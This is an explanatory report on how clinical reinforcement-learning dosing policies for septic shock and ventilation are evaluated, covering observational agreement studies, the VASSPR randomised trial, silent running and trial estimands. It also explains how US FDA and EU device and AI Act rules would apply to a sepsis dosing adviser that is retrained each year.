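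*Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (De Nadal, 2026) studied 155 patients in one hospital whose protocol allowed vasopressin only once norepinephrine reached 0.25 µg/kg/min. The OVISS rule started vasopressin in at least half of its patients at norepinephrine doses of 0.20 or less, where this protocol forbids it. Yet agreement with the protocol, like agreement with the OVISS rule, was associated with lower mortality (30.6% against 52.6%), and the difference remained after adjustment for severity.

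Differences in the severity of shock may partly explain this result. Doctors followed the protocol in 98 patients. The published percentages imply that 35 of them received vasopressin, while the other 63 counted as agreement because their norepinephrine dose never reached the threshold. Patients who never need much norepinephrine tend to survive. Most of the 57 disagreements were patients on high doses whose doctors withheld vasopressin, so disagreement was partly a sign of severe shock. De Nadal warns that the study cannot establish cause.

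The same question applies to VentPilot, a reinforcement learning system for choosing ventilator settings that a team from Seoul, Mayo Clinic and New York published in October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), a commentary by Azra Bihorac, who works on such methods, the team developed the system on 3,002 adults and tested it on the records of 1,294 others. Patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's recommendations had more ventilator-free days, with a difference of 5.0 days among the 283 patients in Seoul and 3.1 among the 1,011 at Mayo Clinic. Ventilator-free days are usually the days in the first four weeks on which a patient is alive and breathing without the machine.

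Bihorac suspects that agreement may be more common in patients who are easier to manage, which could produce such a gap even if the settings made no difference. The VentPilot team weighted its comparison to correct for such differences between patients, but weighting can correct only for what the hospital recorded.

Agreement between a policy's advice and the treatment patients received is still worth reporting. If patients treated as the policy advises had died more often after careful adjustment, that would be a reason to stop. A favourable result justifies further testing, and the VentPilot team presents its result that way.

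### A randomised trial of early and late vasopressin

Trials had already given reason for doubt. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide that uses OVISS to teach clinicians how to read AI studies, cites pooled trials in which vasopressin and similar drugs had a relative risk of death of 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04). It calls the OVISS benefit larger than expected, but adds that timing might explain why earlier trials found so little. In the VASST trial, for instance, vasopressin seemed to help only patients receiving less than 15 micrograms of norepinephrine a minute, about 0.2 µg/kg/min for a 75 kg person.

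*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of when to add vasopressin. VASSPR ran in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho from February 2024, a year before OVISS came out, to July 2025. One strategy added vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose, or its equivalent in other drugs, reached 0.1 µg/kg/min, and the other when it reached 0.4 µg/kg/min. In this cluster-crossover design, hospitals instead of patients were randomly assigned a strategy for their first month, and each hospital then switched between the two every month.

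Alternating the strategies by month protects the comparison against drift, because any improvement in practice during the trial benefits both about equally. The design also fits the question, since hospitals adopt a protocol as a whole and a nurse would struggle to follow two thresholds on the same ward. Doctors could ignore the strategy for any patient. The main analysis counted every patient under the strategy in force when they entered the trial, whatever treatment they received. The main outcome was death within 28 days.

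According to Europa Press' *Administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia* (2026), the trial included 3,959 adults and found no significant difference between the strategies in survival or length of hospital stay. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, was slightly more common with early vasopressin. The lead investigator, Ithan Peltan, concluded that doctors can safely wait to see whether a patient gets worse.

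VASSPR was large enough to be informative. Peltan and colleagues had planned for about 2,050 patients, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 33.0% to 27.6%. With nearly twice as many, the trial had the same chance of detecting a difference of about 4 percentage points. If early vasopressin cut deaths from 40% to 34% among patients whose dose reaches 0.1, and 70% of patients reach that dose, as the planners assumed, the overall fall would be 4.2 points. The trial had a good chance of detecting an effect of that size if most doctors followed the strategies, and a smaller chance if many did not.

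VASSPR tests only part of what OVISS claims. Its two thresholds lie on either side of the OVISS rule's median of 0.20, and the later one is close to the 0.37 at which clinicians typically started vasopressin. If vasopressin saved lives simply because it was started earlier, the trial should have clearly favoured the 0.1 threshold. It did not, which is strong evidence against that explanation.

However, the learned rule's dose threshold varies with lactate, organ failure and time. A quarter of its starts came at doses of 0.08 or below and another quarter at 0.45 or above. If an early start lowered deaths from 33% to 29% in half of patients and raised them from 29% to 33% in the other half, either fixed strategy would give 31%, and a trial like VASSPR would find no difference. A rule that started early only in the patients who benefit would give 29%. VASSPR neither excludes nor supports this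 possibility, and OVISS's evidence for it comes from the comparisons of agreement described above.

### Running in silence

A retrospective estimate is the easiest evidence to obtain for a policy. Before anyone acts on the policy's advice, a hospital can run it silently, feeding it live data and storing its recommendations where no clinician sees them. Desman's team proposed this for their insulin policy.

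Silent running tests whether the inputs exist when the policy needs them. Bihorac's commentary cites a review's warning that retrospective records may contain information nobody had at the time of the decision. For example, a lactate result from blood drawn at 10:00 may arrive at 10:40, but a database can file the result under 10:00. OVISS also shares the timing problem of other binned records because it averages all readings within each hour.

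The hospital also learns how often the policy would interrupt doctors. A rule that recommends vasopressin for 87% of patients on wards where doctors give it to 31% would often conflict with their decisions, and the pharmacy would need to know this before the rule went live.

Silent running tests a sequential policy less fully than it tests a diagnostic system, because the doctors' treatment determines the patient's next state. Once the doctors' treatment differs from the policy's recommendation, every later recommendation is for a patient in a state that the doctors' choices helped produce, and the hospital never observes the states that following the policy would have produced.

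### Doctors at a computer

The next step is to study how clinicians respond to the advice, with no patient at risk. Nagendran and colleagues gave 86 intensive care doctors 16 cases each, drawn from 24 patients, and asked them to prescribe fluid and vasopressor. Each doctor saw some cases with no help, some with the doses other doctors chose, some with the AI Clinician's dose, and some with that dose and a simple explanation of which readings influenced it.

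| What the doctor saw | Average change in fluid dose | Average change in vasopressor dose |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 ml/h (p = 0.87) | 0.04 µg/kg/min (p = 0.20) |
| AI dose | 90 ml/h (p = 0.002) | 0.05 µg/kg/min (p = 0.01) |
| AI dose with explanation | 85 ml/h (p = 0.007) | 0.05 µg/kg/min (p = 0.002) |

The changes are absolute differences, in either direction, from the doses that doctors chose without help. Adding explanations to the advice had no measurable further effect. Doctors in training rated their likelihood of using such a system at 2.55 out of 5, and senior doctors rated it at 2.16, yet the advice changed what they prescribed. Their ratings of the explanations also didn't predict whether they followed the advice, so questionnaires are a poor substitute for observing what doctors prescribe.

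Advice to give more than usual made doctors' doses vary more, while advice to give less made them vary less. A rule like the one from OVISS, which mostly recommends more treatment, might therefore increase the variation between doctors that its developers hoped to reduce.

The experiment measured influence but could not measure benefit, because nobody knows the right dose for these cases. Each case also showed a single moment on a screen, so no doctor saw a patient respond to a dose. A simulation suited to a sequential policy would follow each patient for several hours, take the doctor's actual dose as the next input, and include some bad advice. Nagendran and colleagues mention a study in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners rejected wrong AI advice about a skin problem.

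### Early use on patients

In early live studies, clinicians treating a small number of patients see the system's advice and can refuse it. The 16-patient insulin trial was one such study. Under DECIDE-AI, a 2022 reporting guideline for these studies, researchers should report how often users departed from the advice and why, what errors occurred, how usable the system was, and whether anyone changed it during the study.

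Overrides are hard to count when a sequential policy repeats its advice. Suppose the OVISS rule recommends vasopressin every hour from hour 4, and the doctor declines six times before starting the drug at hour 10. The doctor has accepted one recommendation in seven, or 14%, but if every patient is treated this way, all of them eventually receive the drug. A study could truthfully report acceptance as either 14% or 100%. The protocol should define acceptance in advance, and the log should record each recommendation with its time, the data behind it, the treatment that followed and the reason for any refusal.

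The software also needs a record of the doctor's decision to decline vasopressin. Without it, the software may base later advice on the false assumption that the patient is receiving the drug.

Version control means recording which policy produced each recommendation. A new version should apply only to new patients, because backward induction chooses early treatments assuming that the same policy will make the later choices. In the two-drug example, starting with the strong drug has a value of 0.82 if the mild one follows, but the value falls to 0.79 if an update halfway through switches the second treatment to the strong drug. In VASSPR, which used a much simpler rule, a vasopressin order similarly kept its original threshold even if the hospital changed strategy the next day.

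### The randomised trial and its estimand

Only randomisation removes the doubt about why doctors agreed with a policy. Two 2020 guidelines extend the standard trial checklists to AI systems, SPIRIT-AI for protocols and CONSORT-AI for published reports. Under both, researchers should report the algorithm's version, how missing or poor input data are handled, and how the output enters the clinical decision. Under CONSORT-AI, they should also report an analysis of the system's errors and state what access there is to the system or its code. According to The Bottom Line, the OVISS paper's data-sharing statement lists no data as available.

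A trial also needs a defined estimand, the precise effect it sets out to estimate. The definition specifies the patients, the treatments being compared, the outcome, the summary measure, and how to handle events that interrupt the plan, such as overrides. For a policy that advises doctors, at least two estimands are reasonable, and they can differ a lot.

Suppose that, among 1,000 patients, following the software's advice would lower the risk of death by 4 percentage points for 900 and raise it by 20 points for the other 100. If doctors always follow the advice, it prevents 36 deaths and causes 20, a net gain of 16 lives. If they recognise and override it in only the 100 dangerous cases, the gain is 36. If they override it in a random tenth of cases, the gain is about 14. The effect of offering the advice depends on both the policy and the doctors, so a trial in a hospital with experienced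 specialists may overstate the software's benefit elsewhere.

VASSPR's main analysis estimates the effect of a hospital's strategy, including every departure from it, which suits a decision about adopting a protocol. Dropping the overridden patients, or comparing accepted with refused advice, would bring the problem of agreement back into a randomised trial, because doctors refuse advice for reasons related to the patient's prospects. Researchers who want the effect of full adherence can estimate it with weights based on the probability of an override, but this again depends on having recorded the doctors' reasons.

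In a crossover trial of a learned policy, doctors who receive its advice in March may remember it in April, when their hospital is supposed to work without it. This would shrink the measured difference between the two periods. Longer periods or separate groups of hospitals would reduce the problem but would require more time or more hospitals.

### How few policies reach patients

Frost and colleagues found only three prospective trials among 50 studies, and only two of the other studies used even a simulated environment. In a 2024 systematic review, Otten and colleagues assessed the readiness of reinforcement learning for intensive care. All 36 papers they included reported that the policy outperformed clinicians, but every comparison used retrospective data, and the reviewers judged the risk of bias high throughout. Because every policy came out ahead, these comparisons don't help a hospital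 choose between them. Other kinds of AI in intensive care have a similar record. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* mentions 95 studies of AI for mechanical ventilation, of which 88% were retrospective studies at a single centre and 89% had a high risk of bias.

Cost is part of the explanation, but VASSPR suggests it need not be prohibitive. The trial identified patients automatically from electronic vasopressor orders, took most of its data from routine records, and built the strategy into the ordering software. Intermountain Health, which runs the hospitals, is already using the same infrastructure for further trials.

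The OVISS team plans to bring its model into real clinical settings and later expand it nationally, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*. After VASSPR, a trial comparing the policy with usual care would leave the main question open, because any gain might come from closer attention to the patients. Comparing the policy with a fixed threshold would be more informative, since any remaining advantage would have to come from choosing the right moment for each patient. If that advantage is 2 percentage points, as in the example of the two halves, the trial would need about 16,500 patients, four times as many as VASSPR.

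## Medical device rules in the United States and the European Union

A company that wants to sell a learned policy needs a regulator's permission, and it may need permission again whenever the policy changes. Suppose a company sells software that recommends doses for patients with sepsis. Every hour the software reads the patient's blood pressure, heart rate, laboratory results and earlier doses, then recommends one dose of fluid and one of vasopressor, which a doctor accepts or changes. Each January the company retrains the policy on the previous year's records from the hospitals that use the software.

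### When advice counts as a device in the United States

In 2016 Congress exempted decision-support software from device law if it meets four conditions, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets with examples. The sepsis adviser meets none of them.

| Condition for the exemption | Why the sepsis adviser fails |
|---|---|
| It does not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from tests and monitors | It analyses repeated blood pressure and heart rate readings |
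| It works with medical information, such as single test results or guidelines | Some of its inputs are patterns, which FDA does not count as medical information |
| It supports a health professional's decision without directing it | It gives one specific dose |
| The professional can independently review the basis for its advice | The decision is too urgent for a proper review |

The FDA regards a single laboratory result as medical information, but a sequence of measurements as a pattern. Its examples of devices include software that uses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings to warn of deterioration. The adviser could avoid using a pattern by taking only the latest reading, but it then could not detect whether blood pressure was rising or falling.

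FDA's argument about urgency rests on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions, which grows when people have little time to consider alternatives. The AI Clinician experiment gives some support to this concern, since doctors changed their prescriptions after seeing its suggested doses even though they rated it poorly. FDA lists a sepsis alarm as a device but exempts software that reads a hospital patient's daily blood tests and suggests several suitable intravenous fluids, provided the doctor can review the reasons. The company could redesign its adviser to work this way, but it would then be of little use to a doctor adjusting a vasopressor.

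None of the four conditions concerns stage-dependent effects, drift or irregular timing. Urgency is a poor guide to the danger of a sequential policy. A schedule for prostate cancer treatment could pass the urgency test because it leaves a doctor weeks to think, yet a wrong model of resistance could shorten the patient's life by months. Such software might still be a device if it used a series of PSA readings, because FDA might consider the series a pattern. FDA treats several troponin readings over 24 hours as a pattern, but acknowledges a continuum between a single sample and continuous measurement.

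### The 2026 revision and its critics

Developers and politicians objected to FDA's earlier guidance, from 2022. According to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), critics including the current chairman of the Senate health committee argued that FDA had discouraged innovation by adding conditions that Congress never wrote. The critics have a point about urgency, which the statute does not mention. FDA inferred its restriction on urgent uses from the requirement that doctors be able to review the basis for the advice.

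The FDA revised its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a corrected version on 29 January. The agency no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. National Law Review reported that the 2022 version counted time-critical advice against the condition that software must not direct the doctor. The new version addresses such advice mainly under the condition on independent review.

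Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, quote the FDA commissioner's aim to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". They add that FDA did not ask for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. The updates change nothing for the sepsis adviser, because doctors disagree about the right doses and the advice is urgent. The guidance is not binding, so the company could try to show in usability tests that doctors have time to check each recommendation, but that would be hard for a patient in shock.

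Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, argues that Congress should write separate rules for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He thinks these models should be regulated, but not under the rules for commercial devices. A hospital that retrains its own model knows its patients and how its staff record data better than an outside company does. But it has fewer patients to test each version on, so lighter rules would not remove the need for evidence.

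### Routes to market

A device can reach the US market by three main routes. In a 510(k) submission, the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. A new type of device has no predicate and by default needs premarket approval, the most demanding route. The company can instead file a De Novo request for FDA to place the device in class I or II. FDA can then attach special controls, which are requirements for that type of device.

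The sepsis adviser could not use an insulin controller as its predicate, because the two have different purposes. It would probably need a De Novo request or premarket approval, depending on whether the FDA thought special controls could make it reasonably safe. Insulin controllers are still the closest precedent for software that repeatedly chooses a drug dose.

### The insulin controller as a precedent

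In July 2019 Tandem Diabetes Care asked FDA to classify Control-IQ, software that calculates insulin doses and commands a pump to deliver them. FDA put it in class II in December 2019, and *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets out the requirements. Later products can use the 510(k) route. A letter reposted by Innolitics (2026) shows that FDA cleared Medtronic's software for responding to predicted low glucose this way on 3 February 2026.

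The class covers controllers regardless of how they choose doses, so its rules do not mention reinforcement learning. The table lists the special controls and how each relates to the problems of time.

| Special control | Relevance to stage effects, drift or irregular timing |
|---|---|
| Clinical data on the intended patients in realistic situations, with data or a justification for each compatible drug | Covers changing insulin needs only if the study includes them |
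| Data collection after sale, where FDA considers it necessary | Can reveal drift and rare harms |
| A study showing that users can operate the device safely, and a training plan | None directly |
| Safe treatment during lost communication, and safe operation when data fall outside the specified range | Addresses gaps in the data |
| Secure connections, with specifications for compatible devices, and only suitable glucose sensors and pumps | Limits drift caused by changes in equipment |
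| Documented control of every hazard | Covers any time problem that the company identifies as a hazard |
| A stored log of commands, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections | Lets investigators reconstruct the order of events |
| A safe way to update the software | Helps with corrections after drift, without detecting it |
| An agreed plan with makers of connected devices for handling complaints and reports of harm | Can reveal drift if patients or doctors notice harm |
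| Labels that name compatible drugs and unsafe groups, warn against unsupported use in children, and describe performance and harms | None directly |

The Omnipod 5 controller illustrates the rule on lost communication. According to FDA's summary, reposted by Innolitics, it enters a limited mode after 20 minutes without sensor data and then gives no more than a preprogrammed background dose. Patients can also announce activity such as exercise, when insulin works better, and the controller then reduces delivery and raises its glucose target to 150 mg/dL (about 8.3 mmol/L). The announcement provides information about a change in dynamics that the controller might otherwise detect too late.

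Neither solution is as easy for sepsis. Continuing the last vasopressor dose without a blood pressure reading could be dangerous, and so could stopping it. Because a doctor controls the treatment, the adviser could stop giving recommendations and show the doctor which reading is missing. The company would also find it harder to produce clinical data, because a trial can measure time in the glucose range within days, whereas testing for a difference in deaths from sepsis can take thousands of patients. FDA could write special controls for a sepsis adviser that require results at each phase of treatment, but the insulin controls do not require this.

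### A plan for retraining

Without advance permission, the company would probably need a new submission each January, because a retrained policy could differ significantly in safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has allowed FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device, so the company can make the planned changes without a new submission. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) divides such a plan into three parts.

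The description of modifications lists each specific change, how often it will happen, whether it is automatic, and whether all hospitals get the same version. Our company might propose retraining the same network each January on the latest three years of records, keeping the same inputs and possible doses. It could not use the plan to extend the device to a different disease, because planned changes must stay within the device's intended use.

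The modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The company sets its acceptance criteria in advance. It tests each new version on separate data and compares it with both the original version and the most recent one. If a new version fails and the company cannot resolve the problem, the company must not release that version. A significant departure from the plan would generally make the device illegal to sell without a new submission.

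The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of every planned change, alone and in combination. The company also has to explain how its tests will keep the product safe.

Among the American rules, this guidance addresses drift most clearly. FDA lists observed data drift as an example of what might trigger retraining, and asks how newer records will supplement or replace older ones so that performance reflects current patients and care. But a company that monitors only the inputs could miss that a drug has become less effective.

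Meeting the acceptance criteria is harder for a dosing policy than for software that reads scans, where experts can label the test images. Nobody can label the correct dose for a past patient with sepsis, so the company would have to rely on off-policy evaluation or run a new trial. The best sepsis policy that Sun and Tang evaluated on hourly records had an effective sample of 50 patients out of about 2,750. If 95% of patients survive, an estimate from 50 patients has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Reducing this to 2 points would take an effective sample of about 456, or some 25,000 test records at the same ratio, so the company could set a criterion too strict for its data to test.

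The problem would get worse if doctors usually followed the adviser's recommendations. Suppose they follow the current version 90% of the time, and the retrained version recommends something different at three of a patient's decisions. At each of those decisions, at most 10% of such patients would have received the newly recommended treatment, so no more than about one in 1,000 would have received it at all three. Hospitals could preserve some variety in treatment by randomising between doses that doctors consider equally good.

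The guidance does not mention the stage of treatment. However, FDA asks for test data that represent patients by characteristics such as age, sex, ethnicity and disease severity, "or others, as appropriate", so a reviewer could ask for separate results by stage. These could show harm that an average would miss. For example, if a new version improves survival by 1 percentage point in 90% of patients and lowers it by 5 points in the 10% who need treatment beyond the third day, average survival still rises by 0.4 points.

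The guidance also does not specifically address irregular timing. If hospitals began to measure lactate every two hours instead of every six, the company could treat this as a reason to retest the policy, but it would have to write that trigger into the plan on its own initiative. It would also have to add its own rule that patients already in treatment stay on the old version.

The FDA will consider plans for software that updates automatically, and suggests that companies limit how much these updates can change the software. Yearly updates that are tested before release are easier to control, but for up to a year a policy can recommend doses that no longer suit current patients.

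### Finding harm after sale in the United States

Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused or contributed to. This works best when a failure is obvious, as when a pump delivers ten times the intended dose. Sepsis kills many patients even under good care, so a death caused by a bad update would look like an expected one. If the update raised mortality from 33% to 35%, there would be 20 extra deaths among 1,000 patients, but nobody could tell which deaths it had caused.

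A change control plan can include monitoring of real-world performance, which could detect such a rise if the company had a good comparison. The company could introduce the update at different hospitals in a random order and compare deaths at hospitals that have it with deaths at those that do not, although FDA does not require this design. Comparing this year's deaths with last year's would mix the effect of the update with changes in patients and practice.

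The FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life cycle is still a draft, issued in January 2025. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Until the FDA does so, companies have final guidance on planned changes but only draft guidance on much of the rest.

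### Risk class in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software intended for treating disease and has no equivalent of the American exemption for advice that a doctor can review. Software that only stores or displays records is not a device. In 2017, under the previous law, the EU's Court of Justice held that prescribing software was a device if it used a patient's data to detect drug interactions or excessive doses.

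In the EU, software that informs treatment decisions is normally in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to class III, the highest, if they could cause death or irreversible harm. A wrong vasopressor dose can kill, so the sepsis adviser would probably be in class III. Under the EU's guidance on software, the class also depends on how strongly the output influences care, and the company might use this to argue for class IIb.

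The two systems also classify automated insulin dosing differently. The European regulation puts closed-loop treatment systems, in which a device's own measurements largely determine the treatment, in class III, whereas FDA put its insulin controllers in class II. These classes depend on severity of harm and type of device, not on whether a policy's model allows for stage effects or pools all stages.

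The company would need a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that a national authority has approved to assess devices. A hospital that builds an adviser for its own patients can avoid certification under certain conditions. For example, it must show that no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs at an appropriate level, and it cannot transfer the device to another institution. This exemption partly resembles Gottlieb's proposal for American hospitals, although the hospital must still meet the regulation's basic requirements for safety and performance.

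### Clinical evidence and follow-up in Europe

Every device needs a clinical evaluation, in which the manufacturer gathers and assesses evidence that it is safe and works as intended. Class III devices normally also need a clinical investigation in people, with exceptions such as some changes to a device the manufacturer already sells. An estimate from past records would therefore not usually be enough for the sepsis adviser. The regulation does not require every investigation to be randomised, so the company and its notified body would have to decide whether the design could separate the adviser's effect from that of the doctors' choices.

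The evaluation must consider the alternative treatments currently available, and the company must keep it up to date after sale. These requirements address drift in medical practice, such as a move towards earlier use of vasopressors. For a class III device, the company must update its clinical follow-up report at least once a year, along with a safety report that covers sales, side effects and the balance of benefit and risk.

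The company must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 if a patient has died. It must also report statistically significant increases in less serious incidents that could affect the balance of benefit and risk. These rules could help reveal drift if the company measures the right outcomes and compares them with a suitable baseline. They do not specifically require the company to analyse results by treatment stage or by the time between readings.

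The European system is less flexible about retraining. The company needs the notified body's approval for changes to a class III device that could affect its safety or performance, and a new dosing policy almost certainly could. The device regulation has no direct equivalent of the American plan, so the adviser may need a new assessment each year. That assessment would delay updates that correct for drift as well as unsafe ones.

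### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems. An AI product that is itself a medical device counts as high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess it, as it does for the sepsis adviser. The same notified body can check the requirements of both laws in one procedure.

| Duty under the AI Act | What it means for the sepsis adviser | Relevance to time |
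|---|---|---|
| Risk management | The company identifies and reduces foreseeable risks throughout the product's life | Can cover stage effects, drift and irregular timing, but names none of them |
| Data quality | Data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and suited to the setting of use | Helps with differences between hospitals and outdated records |
| Automatic logging | The system records events during use | Helps to reconstruct when advice arrived |
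| Human oversight | Doctors can understand the system's limits, override it and stop it | None directly |
| Accuracy and robustness | The system performs consistently and copes with errors in its inputs | Partly covers missing or faulty readings |
| Monitoring after sale | The company collects and analyses performance data | Can detect drift |

The EU's reasoning for human oversight resembles FDA's concern about automation bias. FDA considers this bias when deciding which software to regulate, while EU law requires products to be designed so that the people supervising them stay aware of it. Having a button for rejecting advice does not prove that anyone uses it well, and doctors in the randomised insulin trial hardly ever rejected a dose.

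The Act requires developers of systems that keep learning after sale to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence the inputs for later operations. The sepsis adviser carries this risk because its recommendations shape the records used for its next training. To reduce it, the company could record every recommendation and the doctor's response, train on patients whose doctors departed from the advice as well as patients whose doctors followed it, and check each year which doses had become too rare to evaluate. It is less clear whether the duty applies to a policy that stays fixed all year and learns only when staff retrain it.

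Under the AI Act, changes that a company plans at the initial assessment and describes in its technical documents do not count as substantial modifications and do not trigger a new assessment, much as with the American plan. The notified body can still review the same changes under device law.

### Dates and the dispute over overlap

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in one annex, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by certain existing EU laws. These products include medical devices, so the later date applies to the sepsis adviser. The earlier date might apply to an added function that ranked emergency patients for treatment, because the annex also lists emergency triage.

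A product already on sale when the new duties start to apply to products of its kind has to meet them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The company could argue that yearly retraining with the same network and inputs is not a significant change. If regulators accepted that, the adviser could keep learning from its own recommendations for years without being subject to the rule on feedback, although device law would still cover it.

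EU lawmakers wanted AI in health care to be reliable because mistakes can cost lives, but device makers complain that the AI Act repeats much of what device law already requires. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the Act, where most of its duties would not apply to them directly. This would spare device makers duplicate work on risk management and monitoring. It would also remove the direct duty to control feedback in systems that keep learning, unless legislators added that duty to device law, which does not spell it out.
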